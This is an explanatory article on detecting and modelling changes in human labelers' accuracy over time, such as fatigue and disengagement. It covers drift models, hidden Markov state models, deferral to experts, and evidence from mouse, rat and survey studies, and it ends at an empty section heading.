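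Mou and colleagues built a simulated radiologist for their method of deciding when to hand a case to a human. They based its daily pattern on 117,402 reports by trainees. The similarity between each trainee's draft and the corrected version fell over the working day and partly recovered around midday. When they converted this pattern to a realistic range of accuracy, the changes were too small to affect any decision about who should read a case, so they exaggerated the pattern and described the result as a stress test.

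### When researchers cause the impairment

In the studies so far, nobody knew for certain who was impaired, but researchers can know this if they impair people deliberately. In the sleep-deprivation experiment described earlier, accuracy fell from an estimated 93% to 85%, about a fifth of the difference in accuracy between Carla's two states.

A drop of that size is much harder to detect. With Carla's figures, and starting from even odds, about nine gold items from one spell are typically enough to be 99% sure that she is impaired. With accuracies of 93% and 85%, the organiser would need more than 100 gold items from a single evening to be equally sure about that evening.

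Students in the face-matching experiment by Alenezi and colleagues got worse as they went on, but they were supposed to finish all 1,000 pairs. A Mechanical Turk worker could have closed the browser or taken a longer break. Hata and colleagues suggest that tired workers do this, and it may be a large part of why paid workers at home look steadier than volunteers in a laboratory.

### Judgments with no answer key

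Without known answers, researchers often have to rely on agreement between labelers. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, the study that measured runs of identical answers, three native speakers of Setswana labeled 3,565 tweets by sentiment. The study measured their agreement with a version of kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected from guessing. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh.

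If the three annotators were equally accurate, and their errors were independent and spread evenly over the five possible labels, this would mean each went from about 97% correct to about 82%. Harder tweets don't seem to be the cause, since agreement was almost the same for short and long tweets, and for tweets that a language-identification program recognised as mainly Setswana and those it didn't.

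But the errors may not have been independent. Kappa was 0.98 on the 901 tweets that all three annotators labeled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 on tweets they labeled more than a day apart. They couldn't see each other's labels, but they may well have been in the same room when they labeled the same tweet in the same minute. If they discussed the early tweets, they would have agreed more without necessarily being more accurate, and some of the later decline in agreement would only mean that they had stopped working together. The study's explanation is that university deadlines made the student annotators spread their work over more days. Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell from the labels how much accuracy was lost.

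Judgments of taste may have no correct answer, but a person's standard can still change. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two annotators marked 1,000 uses of "rather than" in research papers as annoying or legitimate. They later saw some of the early ones again without being told. One gave the same answer 76% of the time and the other 84%. The first annotator found 11.5% of the uses in papers from 2026 annoying in the main set and 17.9% in a set labeled later, which the researchers think may reflect growing sensitivity to the phrase. The second annotator's share fell from 8.3% to 5.0%.

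We know even less about the people who compare chatbot replies. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list what preference datasets usually omit:

- how long the rater had been working, and when they last had a break
- how heavy their workload was
- what material they had seen beforehand, which could include descriptions of violence or abuse
- what support they had

Records of which tasks each person was assigned are often missing too. They matter because spending the morning reading threats might change how someone compares replies in the afternoon.

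Researchers can't search preference data for collapses in accuracy the way Mou and colleagues searched CIFAR-10H, because there are usually no correct answers. If the data doesn't identify raters, they also can't compare the first half of one person's session with the second. If the pooled preferences change from one month to the next, the same raters may be judging differently, but the company may also have hired new raters, changed its instructions or started collecting replies from a newer model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters come to prefer more validating replies the longer they are exposed to distressing content, but testing this requires records of individual raters that outside researchers don't have.

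## Can a model follow accuracy that drifts?

One way to extend the Dawid–Skene model is to let each labeler's error rates change a little from one item to the next. Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2010) did this without an answer key in *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy*. Several later methods need an answer key because they use a record of which past answers were right.

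### A random walk without gold labels

Donmez and colleagues treat a labeler's accuracy as a random walk, meaning that it changes by a small random amount at each step. Jung, Park and Lease (2014), in *Predicting Next Label Quality*, write this model as $x_t = x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$, where $x_t$ describes the labeler at step $t$ and $\varepsilon_t$ is the random change. They say the model also assumes labelers are "weak learners", meaning that they do better than chance. On yes-or-no questions, accuracy therefore stays between 50% and 100%, which rules out the label swap, in which everyone is usually wrong.

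The organiser can't observe the accuracy directly, so the method tracks it with a particle filter, which keeps a large set of guesses, or particles, each weighted by its plausibility. At each step, the filter moves every guess by a small random amount. When a new label arrives, the filter gives more weight to the guesses under which that label was likely. The weighted average of the guesses is the estimated accuracy.

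A filter with only five particles shows how this works. Suppose Carla's particles are at 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, with equal weights, so her estimated accuracy is 70%. She answers yes to a question to which Anna, who is right 90% of the time, and Ben, who is right 80% of the time, have both answered no. Judging by Anna and Ben alone, the probability that no is correct is 97%. If Carla's accuracy is $p$, the probability that she would answer yes is

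$$0.03\,p+0.97\,(1-p).$$

This is 0.50 for the particle at 50% and 0.12 for the one at 90%, so the lower guesses gain weight and Carla's estimate falls to 64%. A gold item showing that she was wrong would have lowered it to 63%, so two good labelers who agree are almost as useful as a gold item. If Anna had answered no and Ben yes, Carla's estimate would have fallen only to 68%. If nobody else had answered, it would not have changed.

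The current accuracies are also used to calculate the probability of each true label, as in the Dawid–Skene model. Here, the three answers make it 94% likely that "no" is correct.

Donmez and colleagues then use the estimated accuracies to decide which labelers to query next. This reduces the number of labels needed, but each item still needs answers from more than one person, and a labeler who is never queried cannot show that she has recovered. The random walk helps a little, because without new answers the particles spread over the whole range and the estimate drifts towards 75%, the middle. A labeler with a low estimate may therefore eventually be queried again, whether or not she has recovered.

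In experiments by Donmez and colleagues, the method predicted true labels significantly better than a majority vote of all the labelers, even though the vote used more labels. They report that it tracked accuracy "quite well in the absence of gold standard labels". Later papers can give the wrong impression that it needs gold labels, because they discuss it alongside models that need to know whether each past answer was right.

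According to Jung and colleagues, the experiments were "based entirely on simulation". A simulation lets researchers compare the estimates with the true accuracies, but it can't show whether real people drift the way the model assumes.

### Accuracy that returns to its usual level

A random walk has no usual level to return to. After a bad hour, the model expects the labeler to stay bad until new answers suggest otherwise. Jung and colleagues use a more flexible model, called a latent autoregressive model:

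$$x_t=c+\varphi x_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t,\qquad P(\text{right at step } t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x_t}}.$$

The random walk is the special case with $c=0$ and $\varphi=1$. If $\varphi$ is between −1 and 1, $x_t$ tends to return to $c/(1-\varphi)$. For example, $c=0.22$ and $\varphi=0.9$ give a long-run value of 2.2, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. If this labeler's accuracy has dropped to 50%, the predicted accuracy is 55% on the next item and about 76% after seven items. A negative $\varphi$ describes someone who tends to alternate between right and wrong answers.

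Jung and colleagues estimate $c$ and $\varphi$ separately for each worker from a list of which of the worker's answers were right. The model therefore needs a gold label for every past item it learns from, and it does not use other workers' answers.

The test data came from workers who had judged whether web pages were relevant to search queries. The test included only items with known answers and workers with at least 20 judgments. The paper gives the number of workers as 63 in one place and 73 in another, with an average of 163 labels each. The model learned from a worker's first ten results and then predicted, one item at a time, whether the next answer would be right. The baseline was running accuracy, the share of the worker's answers that had been right so far.

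The autoregressive model did better for all but seven workers on log loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions most heavily. Its predictions were right 65% of the time. When it skipped items with uncertain predictions, that share rose to 82%, but skipping did not help running accuracy.

Jung and colleagues also used the predictions to produce new relevance labels. These agreed with expert judgments 79% of the time, compared with 71% for labels based on running accuracy and 59% for the workers' original labels. But the method skipped items whose predicted probability was between 30% and 70%, so some of the improvement probably comes from leaving out the least certain cases.

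### Seven models and ten tasks

Changes in pay can also change a worker's effort. In *Predicting Crowd Work Quality under Monetary Interventions* (2016), Yin and Chen studied Mechanical Turk workers who could earn a bonus for good work on some tasks but not others. Their three datasets cover 300 workers who each did nine word puzzles, 220 who each did ten butterfly-classification tasks, and 80 who each searched ten paragraphs for typing errors.

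Yin and Chen compared seven models that predict whether a worker's next piece of work will be good, given the worker's record and the bonuses. Three were general-purpose machine-learning methods: a support vector machine, a neural network and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. Two were autoregressive models, one of which extends the model by Jung and colleagues. The last two were Markov models. The simpler one predicts from the quality of the last one to three tasks, and the other, a hidden Markov model, assumes that the worker moves between a few unobserved states.

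They trained the models on 80% of the workers and tested them on the rest, using 20 random splits. The random forest did best overall. The table gives its lead over some of the other methods, in percentage points of correct predictions.

| Compared with | Puzzles | Butterflies | Typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running accuracy | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Original autoregressive model | 2.9 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
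| Autoregressive model with bonuses | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.9 |
| Simpler Markov model | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Hidden Markov model | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The original autoregressive model made fewer correct predictions than running accuracy on the puzzles and butterflies, but it had a much better log loss on all three datasets. Running accuracy has a poor log loss because it gives a worker with three good results out of three a prediction of 100%, so the worker's next failure adds a very large penalty.

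These results provide little evidence about drift. The random forest's most useful input was the worker's average performance on all earlier tasks, which mostly reflects how good the worker is in general. Workers also had little time to get tired over nine or ten tasks. The two baselines had no information about bonuses, so much of the improvement over them may come from that information rather than better tracking.

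Yin and Chen's most practical result is that some models can work with few gold labels from a new worker. They gave the models the results of each new worker's first three tasks and varied the share of later results. On the puzzles, the random forest and the hidden Markov model did better with 20% of those later results than either baseline did with all of them. But the models had been trained on workers whose results were all known. With only 12 training workers, all seven models did worse than the original autoregressive model. With 48, almost all of them beat both baselines.

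### Deciding when to hand an item to an expert

Mou and colleagues use a labeler's record to decide whether an image classifier should label a photograph itself or defer to a human expert. The classifier should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right, so the best decision changes as the expert tires.

A recurrent neural network makes this decision, processing the photographs in order and carrying information from one to the next. With each photograph, it also receives a signal showing whether the expert's last known answer was right. This signal is available at every step during training, but in use the expert answers only the deferred photographs, so the network keeps the last known result until a new one arrives.

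Mou and colleagues took the accuracy curves of three of the CIFAR-10H workers described earlier, compressed them into 50 steps, and simulated experts whose accuracy followed them. The table gives the combined accuracy of the classifier and expert.

| Deferral method | Worker 454 | Worker 1004 | Worker 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores time | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Separate rule for each of the 50 steps | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
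| Recurrent network without feedback | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| Recurrent network with feedback | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |

Almost all of the gain remains when the network gets no feedback on whether the expert was right. The network was trained and tested on the same accuracy curve, so it had already learned when this expert would get worse. Feedback added only 0.36 percentage points for worker 454 and less than 0.05 for the other two. The 0.36 is uncertain because it varied a lot between training runs.

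Imperfect feedback still helped somewhat for worker 454. The gain was 0.15 points when results arrived only every ten steps, 0.27 when 30% of them were wrong, and 0.25 when three quarters were missing. Delay probably does the most harm because the expert's state may have changed by the time a result arrives.

An organiser would rarely know in advance when someone will have a bad spell. Mou and colleagues simulated one by lowering the expert's accuracy by 15 points for five steps, without retraining the network. During these dips, the network's lead over the method that ignores time shrank from 3.3 to 2.4 points for worker 454, from 2.2 to 0.7 for worker 1004, and from 0.9 to 0.2 for worker 54. Feedback became more useful, adding 0.58, 0.39 and 0.20 points, but it didn't make up for the loss.

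They also replayed the workers' real answers, and the network beat the method that ignores time by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last difference could be due to chance. This test is weaker than it seems, because the training curves came from those same answers. A second session from each worker would show whether the network had learned anything about the person beyond how one session went.

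Like the query rule of Donmez and colleagues, the system has difficulty detecting when an expert recovers, because it gets no evidence of improvement if it has stopped deferring to that expert. Mou and colleagues suggest still deferring occasionally to check.

The methods differ most in how much they need to know about the right answers:

| Method | Needed to fit the model | Needed to track a labeler |
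|---|---|---|
| Donmez and colleagues | No gold labels | Other labelers' answers to the same items |
| Jung and colleagues | Results of the worker's first answers | Result of every later answer |
| Yin and Chen | Results of every task by the training workers | Results of the first three tasks, and preferably some later ones |
| Mou and colleagues | True label and expert's answer for every training item | Results of deferred items, though it can run without them |

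### How quickly should the estimate change?

Any method that tracks accuracy has to decide how much one new answer should count. A simple version is to update the estimate after each gold item:

$$\text{new estimate}=(1-\gamma)\times\text{old estimate}+\gamma\times\text{result},$$

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a labeler has been right 90% of the time for so long that her estimate is 90%, and she then guesses on ten items. The table shows how far the estimate falls on average during those ten items. It also shows how much the estimate would typically fluctuate by chance (one standard deviation) if she had stayed at 90%.

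| Weight on the newest result (γ) | Average estimate after ten guesses | Chance fluctuation when steady |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 83% | 3 points |
| 10% | 64% | 7 points |
| 30% | 51% | 13 points |

If each new item has a weight of 2%, the period of impairment ends before the estimate has moved far. A weight of 30% lets the estimate reach the right value, but two mistakes in a row by an unimpaired labeler would also lower it from 90% to 44%. A labeler who is 90% accurate will make two mistakes in a row about twice in every 200 items.

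Running accuracy changes more slowly as the record grows, because each new answer is a smaller share of the total. If a labeler gets 90 of her first 100 items right and then guesses on the next 20, her running accuracy is still 83%.

The best weight depends on how fast a worker's accuracy changes. If accuracy follows a random walk, the best weight is roughly the size of a typical step divided by the standard deviation of a single result, which is 0.4 for someone who is right 80% of the time. Steps of one percentage point per item give a weight of about 2.5%, and steps of five points give about 12%. Yin and Chen set a similar rate in their autoregressive models by trying five values and keeping the one that best predicted workers left out of the fitting. That requires known results, so an organiser without gold labels would have to choose the rate some other way.

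Tracking is also slower without gold labels. If the only check on a labeler is whether she agrees with Ben, who is right 80% of the time, she agrees with him on 74% of items when fit and 50% when guessing. Telling those two rates apart takes three to four times as many items as telling 90% accuracy from 50% with gold labels, so a short spell of guessing is more likely to end before the estimate reflects it.

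The estimate is also slow to recover. With a weight of 10%, it is 64% when the ten guesses end, and only 81% after ten more items at 90% accuracy. The organiser would trust some of the guesses too much and then some good answers too little. Analysing the labels afterwards reduces the delay, because the organiser can use later answers as well as earlier ones, but it still blurs the start and end of the spell. The blurring comes from assuming that accuracy changes gradually. A labeler who is always either fit or guessing is never 70% accurate, but the estimate of her accuracy passes through 70% on the way down and again on the way up.

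## Can a model recognise separate fit and impaired states?

Unlike the drift models, a hidden Markov model assumes that a person is always in one of a few states, behaves the same way throughout each state, and switches between states abruptly. "Hidden" means that the model has to infer the state from the person's answers. "Markov" means that the chance of switching depends only on the current state, not on how long it has lasted.

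If a labeler has a 95% chance of staying in the same state from one item to the next, her spells in a state last 1/0.05 = 20 items on average. But one in 20 spells lasts a single item, and about as many last more than 60.

### One confusion matrix per state

The natural extension of the Dawid–Skene model gives each labeler one confusion matrix for each state, plus a Markov chain that determines which matrix produces each answer. Let $y_{jn}$ be labeler $j$'s $n$th answer, $s_{jn}$ her state when she gave it, and $i(j,n)$ the item she was answering. The joint probability of all the answers, true labels and states is

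$$P(y,t,s)=\prod_i \pi_{t_i}\;\prod_j\left[\rho_{j,s_{j1}}\prod_{n\ge 2}A_{j,\,s_{j,n-1},\,s_{jn}}\prod_{n\ge 1}\theta^{(s_{jn})}_{j,\;t_{i(j,n)},\;y_{jn}}\right].$$

As before, $\pi$ is the share of items in each class, and $t_i$ is the true label of item $i$. The new quantities are $\rho_j$, the probability that labeler $j$ starts in each state, and $A_j$, her probability of moving from each state to each other state. Each labeler now has one matrix $\theta_j^{(s)}$ for each state $s$. The likelihood is the sum of this expression over every possible combination of true labels and states. With only one state, it reduces to the Dawid–Skene likelihood.

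The components are all standard, though mostly from different fields. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) gives the static crowdsourcing model, with its joint probability and alternating updates. Crowdsourcing researchers also use hidden Markov models, but the chain may describe the items rather than the labelers. In HMM-crowd, a method discussed in *A Bayesian Approach for Sequence Tagging with Crowds* (2018), the chain describes sequences of true labels, such as the tags on successive words. The same paper develops a model of labelers whose reliability depends on the sequence, and cites a 2013 method by Simpson and colleagues for labelers who change over time.

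Psychologists do use Markov chains to model a person's changing state. *A Dynamic Framework for Modelling Set-Shifting Performances* describes its latent Markov model as a latent class model in which people can move between classes. The likelihood above combines these standard parts but doesn't reproduce any one published crowdsourcing method, so the evidence for it has to come from related models.

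Estimating the extra matrices takes a lot of data. With ten categories and two states, each labeler has 180 free error rates, but each CIFAR-10H worker gave only 200 labels. An organiser would have to simplify the model, for example by assuming symmetric errors or by giving everyone the same impaired matrix.

### Fitting the model

In the Dawid–Skene model, the likelihood is a product of small sums, one for each item. Adding fit and impaired states prevents this separation, because a labeler's state links her answers to one another and each item links the people who answered it. For three labelers who each answer 100 yes-or-no items, the full sum over true answers and labeler states has $2^{100}\times 2^{300}$ terms.

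If everyone answers the same items in the same order, there is an exact shortcut, which is to treat the labelers' combined condition as a single state. Three labelers with two states each have eight combinations. Twenty labelers have more than a million, so larger projects need an approximation. A reasonable one starts from a rough guess at the error rates and switching rates and repeats three steps:

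1. **Update the true labels.** Average each labeler's matrices according to how likely she was to be in each state, and then combine the votes as in the Dawid–Skene model. If Carla has a 50% chance of being impaired on an item, her vote counts as that of someone who is right 70% of the time.
2. **Run forward–backward over each labeler's timeline.** Calculate how likely each answer was in each state. If Anna and Ben both say no and Carla says yes, her answer has a probability of 12% if she is fit and 50% if she is impaired. The forward pass goes through her answers in order and updates the probability of each state. The backward pass returns from the last answer to the first and adds the evidence from later answers.
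3. **Update the matrices and switching rates.** Count errors and switches, using fractions where the state or true label is uncertain. An item that Carla answered with an 80% chance of being impaired counts as 0.8 of an item in her impaired matrix and 0.2 in her fit matrix.

To keep an answer from counting as evidence for itself, the state probabilities in the first step should come from the labeler's other answers, and the label probabilities in the second step should come from the other labelers. Even then the method is approximate, because evidence can loop back to the labeler it came from. For example, Carla's answer affects the estimate of Ben's state, which affects the estimated true label of his next item, which affects the estimate of Carla's state.

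Like EM for the Dawid–Skene model, the procedure can get stuck on a poor solution, so it needs to be run from several starting points. Even unlimited data may not determine all the parameters. *Hidden Markov Model Identifiability via Tensors* (Tune, Nguyen and Roughan, 2013) studies this problem for hidden Markov models in general.

### Five disagreements in a row

The forward pass is simple enough to do by hand. Ben is the reference and, as before, the labeler agrees with him on 74% of items when she is fit and 50% when she is impaired. The organiser starts with a 10% probability that she is impaired. The labeler then disagrees with Ben five times in a row.

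If the labeler's state can't change, each disagreement multiplies the odds of impairment by 0.50/0.26 = 1.92. Five disagreements multiply the odds by 26, raising them from 1/9 to 2.9, a probability of 75%.

Now give her a 95% chance of staying in the same state. The first disagreement raises the probability from 10% to 17.6%, as before. Before the second, the organiser has to allow for a switch:

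$$0.95\times 0.176+0.05\times 0.824=0.208.$$

The second disagreement then raises the probability from 20.8% to 34%. The last column of the table adds the backward pass, so it shows the probability for each item based on all five answers.

| Disagreement | State can't change | State can change | State can change, looking back |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18% | 18% | 56% |
| Second | 29% | 34% | 69% |
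| Third | 44% | 51% | 76% |
| Fourth | 60% | 67% | 78% |
| Fifth | 75% | 78% | 78% |

Allowing switches raises the final figure slightly, because she may have been fit for the first item or two and become impaired during the run. It also changes her influence on the next item, where she has a 75% chance of being impaired. Her expected accuracy on that item is 60%, so her vote has odds of 1.5, compared with 9 for a fit labeler.

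The difference is much larger for a labeler with a long good record. Suppose she agreed with Ben on 74 of 100 items before the five disagreements. If her state can't change, the probability that she is impaired is still only about 1 in 56,000 after the disagreements. If her state can change, that probability is never below 5% before any new item, and five disagreements raise it to at least 71%.

Real spells are harder to detect than this example suggests, because an impaired labeler still agrees with Ben half the time. If the labeler's state never switched, it would take about 25 typical answers from an impaired labeler to move the probability from 10% to 75%, which is more than the average spell contains. The disagreements are also equally good evidence that Ben has started guessing, and the calculation attributes them to her only because it assumes that he is steady.

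### Mice that stop watching the screen

The closest tests of the idea use laboratory tasks in which researchers know the right answer on every trial, so they measure how well a model finds states but not whether it can estimate true labels at the same time.

In *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022) analysed 37 mice that earned water by turning a wheel to show whether a striped pattern was on the left or right of a screen. A mouse's choice depended on the pattern, a preference for one side, its previous choice, and the side where the previous pattern had appeared. The influence of these factors varied with the mouse's hidden state.

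A model with three states described the mice well. In one, which the researchers call engaged, choices mostly followed the pattern. In the other two, the mouse favoured one side, the left in one state and the right in the other. One mouse chose correctly 80% of the time overall, 90% when engaged, and 60% and 58% in the biased states. It was engaged for about 69% of its 5,040 trials and changed state at least once in 71% of its sessions.

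Those accuracies are close to the ones in the running example, but the impairment is different. Unlike a labeler who guesses at random, a mouse that favours the left gives more left answers, so someone who couldn't see the screen could still infer something about its state from its choices.

The older explanation for such errors is that the animal has a fixed chance of ignoring the pattern on each trial, regardless of what it did before, like the labeler in the first section whose state changes at random between items. If a mouse ignored 20% of patterns in this way, its lapses would last 1.25 trials on average. Ashwood and colleagues estimated median durations of 24 trials for the engaged state and 12 to 13 for the biased ones. For all 37 mice, the three-state model was better than the older model at predicting choices left out of the fitting.

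A rival model treated the changes as gradual, letting the influence of the pattern and the side preference follow a random walk, as in the drift models for labelers. The three-state model predicted better for every mouse. The two models did about equally well on simulated data with gradual changes, so the result isn't just a built-in advantage for models with states. This is good evidence that these mice switched abruptly, but it doesn't show that tired people do.

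The evidence from people is weaker. Ashwood and colleagues applied the method to 27 people who compared the motion of two sets of dots. A model with two or three lasting states described 24 of them better than a model with random lapses, but the average improvement was only 0.013 bits per trial, which makes the data 90 times more likely over 500 trials. For the mouse described above, the improvement was 0.09 bits per trial, which makes the data about $10^{24}$ times more likely over 900 trials.

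The human participants were fairly engaged in both states, but leaned towards "more motion" in one and "less motion" in the other, and typically switched six times in a session. The states differed mainly in criterion, in the sense used for the face-matching experiment, so they weren't fit and impaired states either. An organiser who assumed that one of the two fitted states must be impaired would have been wrong about most of these people.

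### Do the states match anything outside the model?

A state inferred from choices is more believable if it also predicts something that the model didn't use. Ashwood and colleagues left response times out of their model and found that these times differed between engaged and biased states in all 37 mice. The most extreme times came from the biased states.

Hulsey, Zumwalt and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements*, measured pupil size, facial movement and running speed in 13 mice. Their model included a disengaged state, in which the mouse mostly didn't respond. From the physical measurements alone, a classifier could tell this state from the best-performing state 88% of the time. It could tell the best-performing state from states in which the mouse responded but did badly 78% of the time. The second figure is more relevant to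 labeling, because a labeler who stops answering produces no labels.

Some models use response times to find the states. In *Diurnal rhythms of choice*, Senne, Xia and colleagues (2026) combined a hidden Markov model with a drift diffusion model, which describes a decision as evidence building up until it reaches a threshold. A quick wrong answer may come from a low threshold, and a slow one from weak evidence, so response times help separate carelessness from difficulty.

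The researchers collected 562,645 trials from 18 rats that lived with the test equipment around the clock. In each trial, a rat had to choose which of two lights was flashing more often. Low-accuracy states were most common around feeding time and early in the light period, while high-accuracy states were most common in the dark. This matches the idea that states reflect a rat's condition, since rats are most active at night. But in a separate test with six rats, changing the room lighting alone also affected accuracy, so some of the daily pattern may come from how easy the lights were to see.

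Giving an animal a drug is a stronger check, because the researchers know when its condition changed. In *Psychedelics shift decision strategies and reconfigure orbitofrontal dynamics*, Delgado-Sallent, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested 84 mice on a similar task and used a three-state model. They gave 42 of the mice psilocybin and 30 ketamine, and compared their performance with that in saline sessions.

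The inferred states changed with the drugs, but toward better performance. On psilocybin or moderate doses of ketamine, mice spent more time in the engaged state, took longer to decide, and were right more often. The changes in state over a session also followed the expected time course of each drug. Cocaine and the sedative diazepam had no consistent effect on accuracy or response time. The study is evidence that fitted states can change with a known change in condition, but not that they can detect intoxication that makes performance worse. Because it compares averages, it also doesn't show that a single session's states are enough to tell whether a mouse had received a drug.

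The drugs also raised the mice's decision thresholds in both the engaged and the biased states. The extended Dawid–Skene model assumes that a labeler's error rates are the same whenever she is in a given state. If a drug or tiredness changes behaviour within each state as well as how often each state occurs, the model will average over those differences in behaviour.

### Careless answers to questionnaires

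Survey researchers have a problem closer to labeling, because they usually don't know the right answers. *Investigating dynamics in attentive and inattentive responding together with their contextual correlates* (Vogelsmeier, Uglanova and colleagues, 2024) studied 71 people who rated their satisfaction with the present moment up to six times a day for two weeks. Together they completed 4,335 short questionnaires.

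The researchers decided in advance how attentive and careless people would answer, which avoids having to interpret an unexpected state afterwards. An attentive person who agrees with "I consider myself happy" should tend to disagree with "I would like to change many things about my current situation". A careless person favours certain points on the scale, regardless of the item's content.

The model classified about 8% of the questionnaires as careless. An attentive person had a 98% chance of being attentive an hour later, and a careless person an 82% chance of still being careless, so careless spells lasted about five hours on average. Fifteen people stayed attentive throughout, and nobody was careless throughout. A static model such as *A Beta Mixture Model for Careless Respondent Detection*, which gives each person a single classification, would miss these changes.

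The model's estimated classification error was much higher for the careless state (29%) than for the attentive one (1%). The questionnaires included four attention checks over two weeks, such as an instruction to select "disagree", and 18 people failed at least one. Those people had a 4% chance per hour of becoming careless, compared with 1% for the others, but they were no more likely to stay careless. This is weak support for the fitted careless state, though so few checks are a poor measure of attention.

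In simulations, the method's accuracy depended heavily on the questions. When 10% of questionnaires were filled in carelessly, with random answers, the method estimated that share almost perfectly. When careless people instead gave the same answer to every item, and the items were similar and all positively worded, it estimated the share at only about 3%. Someone who ticks "agree" ten times could be careless or happy. Adding two negatively worded items raised the estimate to about 8%. In labeling, a careless person who always answers "no fracture" would be similarly hard to notice in a batch with very few fractures.

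### How many states should the model have?

The algorithm can't choose the number of states by how well the model fits the data, because an extra state nearly always improves the fit. Researchers usually fit models with different numbers of states to part of the data and compare how well each model predicts the rest. The choice often still involves judgment.

| Study | Subjects | States chosen | How the choice was made |
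|---|---|---|---|
| Ashwood and colleagues | 37 mice | 3 | Four and five predicted slightly better, but three were easier to interpret |
| Ashwood and colleagues | 27 people | 2 | Best for most participants |
| Hulsey and colleagues | 13 mice | 3 to 5 | Best prediction for each mouse |
| Senne and colleagues | 18 rats | 4 | Prediction kept improving, but only modestly beyond four |

In *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making*, Mohammadi, Ashwood and Pillow (2025) analysed 37 mice doing the same wheel task as the mice in Ashwood and colleagues' study. They chose four states over five, again partly because the smaller number was easier to interpret. Their data included later parts of each session, in which the pattern appeared on one side 80% of the time. The number of states therefore depends on the animal, the task and which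 trials the researchers include.

Extra states can improve a model's predictions without corresponding to real conditions, because they can stand in for anything else the model leaves out. If a labeler's accuracy declines steadily from 90% to 50% over 400 items, a two-state model could describe her as 80% accurate in the first half and 60% in the second. A four-state model could use accuracies of 85%, 75%, 65% and 55%, and would follow the decline more closely, even though she never switched between distinct states.

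A run of unusually hard items can also look like impairment, as can a habit of basing each answer on the previous one. Fritsche, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal regularities shape perceptual decisions and striatal dopamine signals*, found that mice tended to repeat a wrong choice when disengaged but to switch sides after an error when engaged. A model with only one confusion matrix per state doesn't represent such habits, so fitting it may produce an extra state to account for them.

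Even a real state may not be an impairment. Mohammadi and colleagues found that "disengaged" mice still did well when the pattern usually appeared on one side, because they favoured that side. Mice were also more likely to disengage after earning many rewards, perhaps because they were no longer thirsty. *Latent Markov Latent Trait Analysis for Exploring Measurement Model Changes* by Vogelsmeier, Vermunt and colleagues (2020) points out that people answering surveys may start to interpret a question differently or change how they use the scale. Similarly, a labeler may enter a new state halfway through a project because they have reread the instructions.

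Without gold items, an organiser can compare models only by how well they predict held-out labels, and the best model by that measure may not be the best at recovering the true labels. An extra state that captures a habit shared by several labelers would improve the predictions even if the habit makes their labels worse. To find out whether a fitted state is an impairment, the organiser could ask an expert to check 20 of the items that the model assigns to it. A labeler guessing on a balanced yes-or-no task should have about ten of them right, and a fit labeler about 18.

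## When do the labels alone reveal a labeler's states?

Fitting a two-state model to a labeler's answers produces two states, even if the labeler never changes. Whether unlimited labels could determine a labeler's real states depends mainly on how long each state lasts and whether other people labeled the same items. We assume for now that a labeler's state is unrelated to the items she gets and to other labelers' states.

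### One labeler and no answer key

When Carla is the only labeler on a balanced yes-or-no task, half her answers are yes in both states, as the opening example showed. The order of her answers contains no information about her state either. To see why, write yes as +1 and no as −1, and let $t_n$ be the true label of her $n$th item. Let $e_n$ be +1 if she gets that item right and −1 if she gets it wrong. Her answer is then

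$$x_n=t_n e_n.$$

For any given pattern of right and wrong answers over $N$ items, each possible sequence of answers comes from exactly one sequence of true labels. Carla's errors are symmetric, so the pattern gives no information about the true labels. If the items arrive in random order, all $2^N$ sequences of true labels are equally likely, and so are all $2^N$ sequences of answers. This holds for every pattern of errors and therefore for every pattern of states, so the organiser learns nothing from Carla's answers about when she was impaired.

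This proof holds however long a spell lasts. Even if Carla guessed for a month, her answers would still look like those of a fit labeler.

The proof needs balanced classes and symmetric errors. If yes is correct for 70% of the items, Carla answers yes 66% of the time when fit and 50% when impaired, so the organiser could notice a change if the spells are long. The organiser still couldn't tell how accurate Carla is, because a labeler who is right 82% of the time also answers yes 66% of the time if yes is correct for 75% of the items. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) describes the same problem, in which the frequency of each answer depends on both the labeler's errors and the share of items in each class.

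### A new state for every item

More labelers don't help if Carla's state changes at random from one item to the next. Let $w_s$ be the probability that she is in state $s$. If the true label is $k$, the probability that she answers $l$ is

$$\bar\theta_{k,l}=\sum_s w_s\,\theta^{(s)}_{k,l},$$

which is an entry of her average confusion matrix. Her state on one item gives no information about her other answers or anyone else's, so the probability of the whole dataset is the Dawid–Skene likelihood with $\bar\theta$ as her matrix. The opening section used gold items to show that such a labeler looks just like one who is always right 70% of the time, and this proof extends the result to any number of labelers and classes.

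Many other pairs of states have the same average accuracy. Carla could be right 80% of the time on half the items and 60% on the rest, or always right on 40% and guessing on the other 60%. *Fundamental limits for learning hidden Markov model parameters* (Abraham, Gassiat and Naulet, 2021) states the general result that different sets of states can produce the same data when the hidden states are independent.

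In the opening section, a wrong answer to a gold item raised the probability that the labeler was impaired to 83%, but only because the organiser already knew the accuracies of 90% and 50%. With accuracies of 80% and 60%, the same wrong answer would raise it to 67%. We can't tell from the labels which figure is right. This doesn't affect the estimates of the true labels, though, because every pair of states with the same average accuracy gives the same probability for each true label.

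### Three gold items from one spell

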